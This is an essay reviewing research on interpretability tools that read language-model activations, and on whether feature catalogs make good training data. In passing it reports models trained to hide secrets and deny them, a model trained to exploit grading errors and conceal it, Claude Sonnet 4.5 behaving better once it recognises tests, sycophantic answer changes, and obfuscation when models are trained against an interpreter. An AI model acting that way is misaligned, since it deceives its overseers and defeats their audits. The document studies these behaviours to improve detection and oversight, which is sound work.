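Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted an assistant that could handle questions unlike those in its training data. They fine-tuned copies of four models, including Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5, to read activations from the originals. For the openly available models, they used about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Nearby text (600,000).** The oracle receives one or more activations and has to predict the words just before or after them. Half of the passages came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots.
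- **Yes-or-no questions (336,000).** These came from seven existing datasets. A typical question is whether a movie review is positive or whether a statement is true.
- **Instructions (64,000).** These came from the LatentQA data.

The largest group needs no labels, because any text supplies its own right answers. None of the examples came from an interpretability catalog.

To insert an activation v into the oracle, the team adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

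new h = h + |h| × v/|v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). Without this rescaling, a large activation could outweigh everything else in the oracle. In an earlier version that replaced h, the activations grew as much as 100,000-fold during training.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four kinds of models with hidden knowledge or behavior. Researchers had already tried other methods on the same or similar tasks, including some that examined the models' internals and some that relied on questioning the models.

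- **A secret word.** Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
- **The user's gender.** These models had learned the user's gender in training but denied knowing it. The oracle again beat the earlier interpretability methods.
- **A hidden instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B received coded instructions that it followed but would not reveal. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.
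- **Harmful training.** Six models had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training. An AI agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, the same as one that used a specialized method. This was enough to identify the topic of the training.

The oracles had never trained on activations from a model altered in this way, so these results are good evidence of generalization. But the altered models were simple, each with one unusual behavior, and real training changes many behaviors at once.

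More varied training data helped. The team compared the original models with oracles trained on the LatentQA data alone, then added the yes-or-no questions and finally the nearby-text examples. The full mixture did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the team also trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one whose training data was 60% nearby-text examples did better on most measures than the one with none, and the oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. However, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data came within the margin of error of the best earlier interpretability methods on all three secret-keeping tests.

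### Adding catalog entries to the mixture

Karvonen and colleagues also tried using a catalog as training data. They trained autoencoders with 65,000 features on three layers of Qwen3-8B and generated descriptions for 20,000 features per layer. They kept about 45,000 descriptions that scored above 80% on the detection test and turned each into four yes-or-no questions, which produced about 180,000 examples. For a feature active on scenes in sports stadiums, the questions might be whether it is related to stadiums, sports, libraries or hospitals. Another set of examples required the oracle to predict the passages that activate a feature most strongly.

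The oracle became much better at describing features, but still no better than GPT-5 mini, the model used in the standard labeling procedure. It improved slightly on some yes-or-no tasks. On the tests with hidden secrets, it hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse. The descriptions cost about $1,000 to generate. The team left the catalog data out of the final mixture.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing catalog entries as extra training data for a general assistant, and the result is discouraging, though preliminary. The 45,000 descriptions are few compared with the hundreds of millions of features in Gemma Scope 2. Each example contained a single feature, whereas a real activation in these autoencoders combines about 80, so training on single features may not prepare a model to read whole activations. Nobody seems to have tried training an oracle on complete lists of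 the features active on each token.

### Nearby text and guesswork

Training an oracle to predict nearby words is useful, but it can also teach the oracle to answer questions by recovering the input text from an activation, which researchers call text inversion. For example, if the text before an activation mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle could recover those words and report that the model is thinking about modular arithmetic. The answer would be right, but anyone could have gotten it by reading the text.

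*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test whose answers are not in the input text. Researchers fine-tune a model on invented biographies, which stores the facts in its weights. They then give the model only a person's name and ask the assistant that reads its activations for a fact, such as the person's favorite food. Assistants trained with LatentQA's method did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

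Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. The oracles for the openly available models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, up from 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The altered models got more than 80% right when asked directly. It is unclear how much of this knowledge an oracle could recover, because a name alone may not bring every fact into the activations. On a related dataset, simple probes reached only 25%.

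A harsher assessment followed in 2026. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the released oracles for Qwen3 models, including three tasks in which nearby text could not help:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the model wrote it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- **Flattery.** The model had changed its answer to match the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.
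- **Missing information.** A logic puzzle lacked a necessary fact, and the oracle could not identify what was confusing the model.

The oracles did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on all three. They were better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to stop, the oracles' correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activations.

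An oracle is a capable language model, so it can also answer from what it already knows rather than from the activations. Such answers dominated the results when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, so they recommend that every evaluation include a run without activations. The oracles did detect small artificial changes to a model's activations before the changes affected its text, and they did fairly well on multiple-choice questions. The researchers consider the weaknesses fixable, but their results are strong evidence against relying on the 2025 oracles for safety work.

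These failures resemble those of the co-folding models that still placed ATP in a disrupted binding pocket. In both cases, a shortcut was enough to score well on familiar tests, and researchers exposed it by changing the relevant cause while keeping the superficial cues the same.

### Better questions and a benchmark

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA data. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated instruction that may be hard to recover from the activations. An oracle that has to answer them anyway learns to guess or give vague answers.

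They replaced these questions with new ones about the subject model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations on the first part. They told Claude to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but could plausibly be answered from the activations. They also trained the oracle to predict the subject model's own text instead of text from web pages, gave it activations from five neighboring layers, and inserted them more strongly.

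To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tasks. In one, the oracle receives activations for identical words in different contexts and should give different answers. In others, it has to name a secret word, predict the answer a model would give if interrupted, or recognize that a model is about to backtrack. The team adjusted the scores so that guessing earns zero.

| Training recipe | AObench score |
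|---|---|
| Original oracle | 0.244 |
| Original with new questions | 0.310 |
| Original with the model's own text instead of web pages | 0.274 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

Changing the questions helped more than any other step. At first it increased hallucination, because an oracle that makes specific claims can be wrong in more ways. With the remaining changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues say the oracle became marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. They also warn that the AI judges used for several of the scores are unreliable.

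They dispute one of the earlier criticisms. On their own flattery task, the original oracle was right only half the time, mainly because it nearly always answered "No". But it still tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user. Given one case with flattery and one without, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time. A user could use this signal by setting a different threshold, so simple accuracy understated what the oracle had detected.

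Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the team asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but the method gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

Oracles trained on one narrow task could match a simple probe but never clearly beat it. In an early trial, a version given the full text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle, although the team does not consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles might still help researchers find where a model stores information, but they would add little to monitoring a model by reading its text.

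*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also addresses hallucination, using a tool trained on 165,760 short texts, each with two questions and answers written by another language model. The tool reconstructs the original text from activations, and further training favors its better attempts. Because the goal is to recover the text, a good score shows that the tool reads activations accurately but not that it finds anything beyond the text.

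### Predictive Concept Decoders

An activation oracle answers without showing which part of the activations it used. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. Coauthor Jacob Steinhardt, who also worked on LatentQA, argues for training such tools end to end.

The tool has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a few active concepts, and a decoder uses them to answer a question. The encoder calculates

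a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Here a is the subject model's activation on one token. W_enc and b turn its 4,096 numbers into strengths for 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. With four concepts of strengths 0.2, 3, 1.5 and 0.1, keeping the top two would give 0, 3, 1.5 and 0. W_emb then turns the remaining strengths into a list of numbers that the decoder takes as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question as input, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

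Huang and colleagues trained both parts on ordinary web text, without any labels. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the first two pieces, and the encoder received its activations on the second. The decoder then had to predict the third piece from the encoder's concepts:

loss = −Σ ln P(next token given the concepts and the third piece so far)

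The correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the decoder gives it a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if the decoder gives it 10%. To lower the loss, the encoder has to pass on information about what the model has read and what is likely to come next.

Nearly a third of the concepts were inactive after 72 million tokens of training. The team added a term to the loss that pushes inactive concepts toward activations they almost respond to, which kept more than 90% active. The concepts became easier to describe with more training, but the improvement began to level off past about 100 million tokens. Ordinary autoencoders that kept 50 features active overtook them. The team suspects that predicting text is too easy a task to keep improving the concepts. It used the version trained on 72 million tokens for its other experiments.

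The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They trained on 78 attributes and kept age and gender for testing. After enough pretraining on web text, the tool did about as well as a LatentQA assistant that could read the full activations.

The team also replaced the learned encoder with its best sparse autoencoder, kept frozen, and this version did poorly. The autoencoder's features were good for rebuilding activations, but evidently passed the decoder too little of the information it needed. In a separate test, the team inserted known concepts into the activations and compared the descriptions of the 16 best-matching directions in each dictionary. More of the autoencoder's descriptions were directly relevant, so in these experiments its dictionary was more useful to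 a human reader, even though it worked less well as part of a trained tool.

The frozen autoencoder result is weaker evidence against using catalogs as training data, mainly because the experiment replaced part of the tool with the autoencoder's features and never trained the tool on descriptions of those features. The team also trained the autoencoder on a modest amount of web text, far less than the large public catalogs used.

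Huang and colleagues used descriptions after training to check the decoder's answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts or responsibility. This supports the decoder's answer, although the description is broad and also covers punctuation marks. The example still shows how a catalog could help people audit a tool that was not trained on it.

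### Tools that learn from labels and experiments

Other researchers have trained tools on the kind of data that catalogs contain, and these tools have helped make more catalogs. In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained an explainer on a catalog of neuron descriptions. Their procedure scores descriptions much as OpenAI's did, but with a model fine-tuned to predict the activations. Huang and colleagues used this procedure to label all 32,768 of their concepts.

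Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of data, with only tens of thousands of examples:

- descriptions of what a model's features represent
- results of experiments that change the model's activations
- measurements of how much particular words in the input affect the output

A typical experiment copies an activation from one input into the model's run on another and records whether the output changes, much as Lu and colleagues swapped activations between proteins. The results are repeatable, which makes them more like PDB entries than feature descriptions are. The experiments also take little human effort because a computer can run them automatically.

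The trained models could describe features that were not in their training data. They also explained their own computations better than a different model explained them, which suggests they had some access to their own internals. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* uses its title as the name for the wider effort to train models to report accurately on themselves.

The training answers need not describe the exact model that learns from them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fit the trained model's own behavior better than the behavior of the model it had learned to explain. This happened only when the training answers stayed close enough to the trained model's behavior. A catalog of one model might therefore help train assistants for similar models, but probably not for very different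 ones.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, provide the clearest example of a catalog as training data. They insert a feature's direction v into a language model in place of a word and have the model explain it. Models can sometimes do this without training, but unreliably. Pepper and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train only a small adapter on pairs of directions and labels:

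new v = s × v + c

Here s is a single number and c is a list as long as v, so for a model with 4,096 activations per token, the adapter has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. It still made the model's explanations reliable enough that its labels for autoencoder features scored better than the labels used in training. The later version, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, notes that the field already produces such pairs in large numbers.

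A tool can evidently improve on an imperfect catalog, perhaps because errors in individual labels partly cancel out. But the adapter is far too small to store the meanings of thousands of features. It probably learned from the labels how to present a direction so that the model could use its existing knowledge. If so, a fairly small catalog may be enough, and millions more entries would add little. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, learned all its weights from protein data.

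Compiled programs are another possible source of reliable labels. A compiler can convert a short program into the weights of a neural network, so researchers know in advance what each part does. None of the assistants above were trained on such networks. An assistant trained on many of them would learn from correct descriptions, but it might not generalize to ordinary networks, whose parts rarely have such clear functions.

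### Passing activations through text

A natural language autoencoder converts an activation into a passage of English, rather than using a fixed list of features, and then converts the passage back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such systems on three Claude models at Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and another, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

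The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean h|²)

Here h is the real activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. If the average squared error is 0.15, and always guessing the mean activation would give 0.5, the share of variance explained is 0.7.

Training that started from untrained copies of the subject model failed because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these guesses brought the share explained to 0.3–0.4. Joint training, which needed no labels, then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

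The descriptions led to at least one discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as really being a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. The team therefore looked for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and found some.

They also audited a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in how it was graded and to conceal this. AI agents with the autoencoder's descriptions could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on similar general text did not reliably do better than agents without one. The sparse autoencoder's fixed dictionary had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected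 them, whereas a description in English can express such a combination without a dedicated feature.

The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training did not make these less common. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once.

A more serious problem is that a description can help reconstruct an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an independent version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes still did better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining it.

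In an experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced Claude's initial guesses with entirely implausible statements and then trained as usual. The system reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that started from plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, which worsened the reconstructions only slightly, but a consistent set of false statements could also pass that test. The truthfulness of the descriptions therefore depends largely on the initial guesses, which a language model produces by guessing what another model might be thinking.

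Other results show that the descriptions contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of attributes that a model may detect but not report, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on it. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Text inversion is an unlikely explanation, because a reader with the text alone could not easily have matched this accuracy.

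The method also works on fine-tuned copies of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using it to describe how a model's activations differ before and after fine-tuning. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the descriptions revealed the word. On the harder task of identifying harmful training, the method beat one that only questioned the model, but it did not beat the best specialized tools.

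Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped that a trained verbalizer would make a good starting point for an activation oracle. When they fine-tuned it on the LatentQA questions, it did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But a model first trained just to predict the preceding text often did as well and took less compute to train.

### What each tool learned from

The table counts each approach once, by the data that its developers used in the final version.

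| Tool | Training data | Catalog entries? |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Questions about a model's instructions and text | No |
| Activation Oracles | Nearby text, yes-or-no questions and LatentQA data | No |
| Improved Activation Oracles | The model's own writing and questions about it | No |
| Faithful Activation Verbalization | Short texts and questions about them | No |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Web text, then questions about users | No |
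| Natural language autoencoders | Guesses written by Claude, then unlabeled activations | No |
| Neuron explainer | Neuron descriptions | Yes |
| Models that explain their own computations | Feature descriptions and experimental results | Yes |
| Adapters | Directions with labels, including autoencoder features | Yes |

Six of the nine tools, including all the general question-answering assistants, used no catalog entries. The other three learned mainly to describe more neurons or features, and only one of them also learned from the results of experiments on a model's activations.

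## 2025 and 2026: arguments over using interpretability catalogs as training data

Most interpretability assistants have learned without a catalog. Whether later assistants should use one depends partly on what people want from interpretability. Three researchers published different answers in December 2025.

### Three views of interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, finds a task on current models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. It now considers that choice of measure a mistake, because a lower error did not show what the autoencoders were good for. It still likes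 them for finding the unexpected, but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers know what they are looking for. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features, which had taken years of effort to develop, did not work any better.

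Leo Gao of OpenAI still wants a full understanding of how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares such understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from its printed output. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

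As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with a 2022 explanation of one simple behavior, which involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this in new models it had trained to be easy to interpret, not in existing ones.

Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of *Predictive Concept Decoders*, proposes training specialized assistants that would be superhuman at understanding other models. Researchers would choose a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, train an assistant on a lot of data for that task, and design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned. In one of the tasks Huang and colleagues suggest, the assistant receives a description of a behavior and chooses neurons to switch off. It is rewarded if the behavior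 changes and penalized if unrelated behaviors change too.

Steinhardt's plan most resembles AlphaFold 2, since a network would learn a difficult task from data and people would use its answers. But the training data would come from experiments on the subject model, without anyone first having to describe that model's neurons. Steinhardt values lists of features because people can inspect them, whether or not they match the model's true structure.

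### A mostly implicit comparison

None of the three mentions AlphaFold or the PDB. Within interpretability, the idea that a catalog might prove useful in the way the PDB did is mostly implicit in work that trains tools on feature labels.

*Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (2026) compares a proposed physics database to the PDB, which it calls the textbook precedent for a community data system. The database would hold data from angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES), a technique that uses light to knock electrons out of a material and reveals how they behaved inside it. The paper also stresses that the PDB "was not created for AlphaFold" but to give structural biology a lasting shared record.

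Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and distrusts long-term bets without milestones. One commenter on the post objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The PDB's history seems to support the commenter, since it was almost 50 years old when AlphaFold 2 appeared, but biologists and drug designers had used its structures throughout, so its funders had good reasons to continue even on a ten-year view. Interpretability catalogs have been less useful to their readers so far, so the case for enlarging them depends more on their possible value as training data.

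### Measured facts and disputed units

Feature catalogs are much less repeatable than protein structures. Two laboratories that measure the same protein under similar conditions should get nearly the same structure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features each for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in every version. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a catalog is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

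The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the field still has no satisfactory definition of a feature. An autoencoder's training text also affects which features it finds. Autoencoders trained on the kind of general text used to train language models usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one.

Descriptions are unreliable too. In one experiment covered by the survey, people interpreted directions in the language model BERT by reading the passages that activated them most strongly. They gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection the passages came from. Even an arbitrary direction often seems to have a plausible meaning, so the survey recommends treating every description as a hypothesis.

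One reply is that imperfect labels can still train a good tool. Li and colleagues used labels from Neuronpedia to train Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features. For new features, its descriptions predicted activity slightly better than Neuronpedia's labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43. But if the models that write the labels all tend to miss the same thing, a tool trained on those labels will probably miss it too.

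A stronger reply is to collect the results of repeatable experiments instead of descriptions. In one such experiment, Li and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed, for example from France to Italy. After training on such results, Qwen3-8B predicted the outcomes of new experiments on itself exactly right 64% of the time, up from 5% before training.

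Catalogers can also keep the evidence behind each description. The physicists propose grading entries by quality and keeping the original data, because earlier structural databases often provided only processed results. The PDB took a similar step when it began to require X-ray data. If an interpretability catalog stored the passages, activations and experiments behind each label, later researchers could correct or replace the label.

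### Whether anyone needs a permanent archive

Biologists needed the PDB because nobody could produce a protein structure on demand, whereas anyone with a model can generate its activations with little compute. The assistants Steinhardt has in mind could therefore be trained on data generated from the subject model instead of a stored archive, as Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were.

Descriptions are harder to produce than activations, so it matters how many a tool needs. Li and colleagues report that 0.8% of their labeled features, or 1,024 per layer, were enough to reach 71% to 89% of the final scores. OpenFold also did well with a small part of the PDB, but Li and colleagues' percentages include what the model could already do without training. On a 100-point scale of agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, the model scored 40 without training when the researchers took the best of five attempts,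 about 54 with the small sample, and 76 with the full set. On predicting activations, the small sample did no better than the untrained model. A large catalog therefore did help the tool describe features, but the improvement from 54 to 76 took about 125 times as many labels.

A single experiment takes little compute, but there are too many possible experiments to run them all. A layer with 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and researchers could test each pair on any number of texts. Each test normally requires a separate run of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes faster approximations, but it is unclear whether they are accurate enough.

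Someone has to choose what data to collect, and human understanding can help with that choice. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model treat a test as real use. Likewise, someone has to notice that a dictionary lacks a refusal feature before adding chats to its training data. Protein scientists made similar choices when they sought out unfamiliar protein families and gave less weight to near-copies. People who read a catalog could choose better training data for an assistant, even if the assistant never trains on the catalog's entries.

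### Whether features carry over to new models

A protein structure that was correct in 1971 is still correct, but a language model may be out of date within months, and its successor has different weights. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries describe Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced. Old catalog entries can help train tools for new models only if the old and new models have enough in common.

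*Less is Enough* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that different models share features. The researchers used an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B to find features that were missing from a set of training examples, then generated new examples to cover them. Training on these examples improved models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The Qwen model gained more from Llama's features than from its own. The researchers infer that the models share a feature space, but more varied examples might help any model, whether or not its activations are organized like Llama's.

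Li and colleagues tested abilities closer to those an assistant needs. They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on new features and on whole activations, which none of the models had trained on.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Agreement with feature labels (0–100) | Correlation with whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76 | 0.50 |
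| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74 | 0.34 |

The predecessor did as well as the model itself, while the much larger Llama did worst. For the last row, the team first trained a map from the small model's activations to the large one's, which recovered much of the lost performance. Models can therefore read close relatives well and other models less well. But every model in the table was trained on labels for Llama 3.1 8B, so the test does not show whether those labels would help with a different subject model.

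Other researchers are trying to reuse features directly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) is about moving features from one model to another, and *SharedSAE* (2026) is about using a single dictionary for several models. If this approach works well, catalogers could label a feature once and reuse the label across models. Paulo and Belrose's result is a reason for caution, because even two dictionaries for the same model may share fewer than a third of their features.

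Researchers could also depend less on transfer. Biologists study a few species, such as fruit flies, in great depth, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that interpretability researchers could similarly agree on a few standard networks. These would stay fixed, as proteins do. Google DeepMind warns, however, that very small models may have quirks that do not generalize. Gao hopes that general knowledge will last longer than facts about any one model, and expects researchers to learn from a fully understood small model how to interpret the next larger one.

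Steinhardt's approach largely avoids the problem, because researchers can generate new data and train a new assistant for each model. Training runs as short as those in *Predictive Concept Decoders* make starting again practical, which it never was for the PDB.

### Blind tests and a second source of data

CASP could compare methods fairly because every protein had a structure that experimenters could measure and keep secret. Interpretability researchers can set up a similar test by training a hidden goal into a model and having others look for it. Google DeepMind praises one such exercise but points out that the investigators received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

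Planted secrets may also be easier to find than aims that arise on their own. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly considers lying. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss strategic deception. CASP did not have this problem, because its targets were the same kind of natural proteins that biologists wanted to predict.

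In a closer equivalent to CASP, competing tools would predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Organizers could choose a new model and a list of changes to its activations, collect the predictions, then make the changes and score the predictions against the results. The answers would be objective, and nobody could know them in advance. Such a contest would show which tools describe a model's computation accurately, though a tool could win and still be poor at detecting a model's hidden aim.

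AlphaFold 2 had a second catalog, the sequence databases, which provided evidence about proteins whose structures nobody had measured. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is ordinary text, together with the subject model's activations on it. Huang and colleagues found that more training on web text helped their assistant recognize jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When a jailbreak presented the harmful request as part of a story about a dream, the assistant recognized the request in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method, including asking the model itself.

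Text is a weaker second source of training data than protein sequences are. Correlated mutations in those sequences are evidence about a protein's shape, but an assistant can do well on text by recovering nearby words, without learning why the model will act as it does.

### Trusting an interpreter that nobody understands

A drug designer can use AlphaFold without knowing how it works, because if it predicts that a compound fits a protein, a chemist can make the compound and measure whether it binds. An auditor looking for a hidden aim in a model often has no such measurement, and may be using an AI assistant precisely because the model's behavior looks harmless. The auditor then has to decide whether to believe the assistant if it reports finding nothing.

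Developers may use an assistant's reports to decide how to train a model, whereas AlphaFold's predictions do not change the proteins they describe. One commenter on Gao's post warns that using the reports this way encourages obfuscation. If developers keep adjusting a model until the assistant stops reporting a problem, the model may still have the problem in a form the assistant cannot detect.

Models are usually best at explaining themselves, so the most accurate interpreter may be a copy of the model under suspicion. If that model has a hidden aim, the copy might have it too. Li and colleagues also warn that convincing self-explanations could lead people to trust a model too much. They say that in high-stakes cases, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

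One way to check an explanation is to intervene on the model. Llama 3.1 8B often gets decimal comparisons wrong, such as by saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked their assistant which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. This makes sense, because September 11 comes after September 9. Earlier researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. Researchers can test an answer like this by experiment, so they don't have to trust the assistant.

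Google DeepMind recommends this kind of validation, and prefers predictions about the model's behavior to predictions about its features. But interventions work best for checking a specific claim. If an assistant finds no hidden aim, there is no particular neuron to suppress, so the auditor can only test the assistant on models with known secrets and hope the results carry over.

Another safeguard is a readable bottleneck, such as the short list of concepts that an auditor can inspect in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. The bottleneck reduces accuracy. For one type of jailbreak, removing it more than tripled the rate at which the assistant recognized the harmful request. In another test, the model used a secret hint to name a large prime number, but when asked, its explanation usually described a clever trick of its own instead. The version without a bottleneck was also the best at revealing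 the hint.

The list is also hard to read if its descriptions are poor. In one example, the subject model assumed that a user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can guess the connection, but might not have found it without already knowing the answer. Auditors therefore need good descriptions even for an assistant that learned without them.

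Gao would rather replace trust with understanding. One of Gao's proposed tests is to replace a model's activations with predictions made from written explanations of its features, and see whether the model still works as well. Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the field's strictest tests. A commenter doubts that the goal is possible, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and a hidden structure anywhere in it could invalidate an explanation.

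Nanda's team replies that partial understanding can be useful, as it was in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. The audit revealed bad behavior that ordinary tests had missed, but it could not show that nothing else was hidden.

Steinhardt suggests training assistants to make claims that people can test, and rewarding the assistants for how well people perform tasks with their help, so that human understanding directly affects training. Researchers would need to be able to check the answers to these tasks independently, or the training might reward explanations that are persuasive but wrong.
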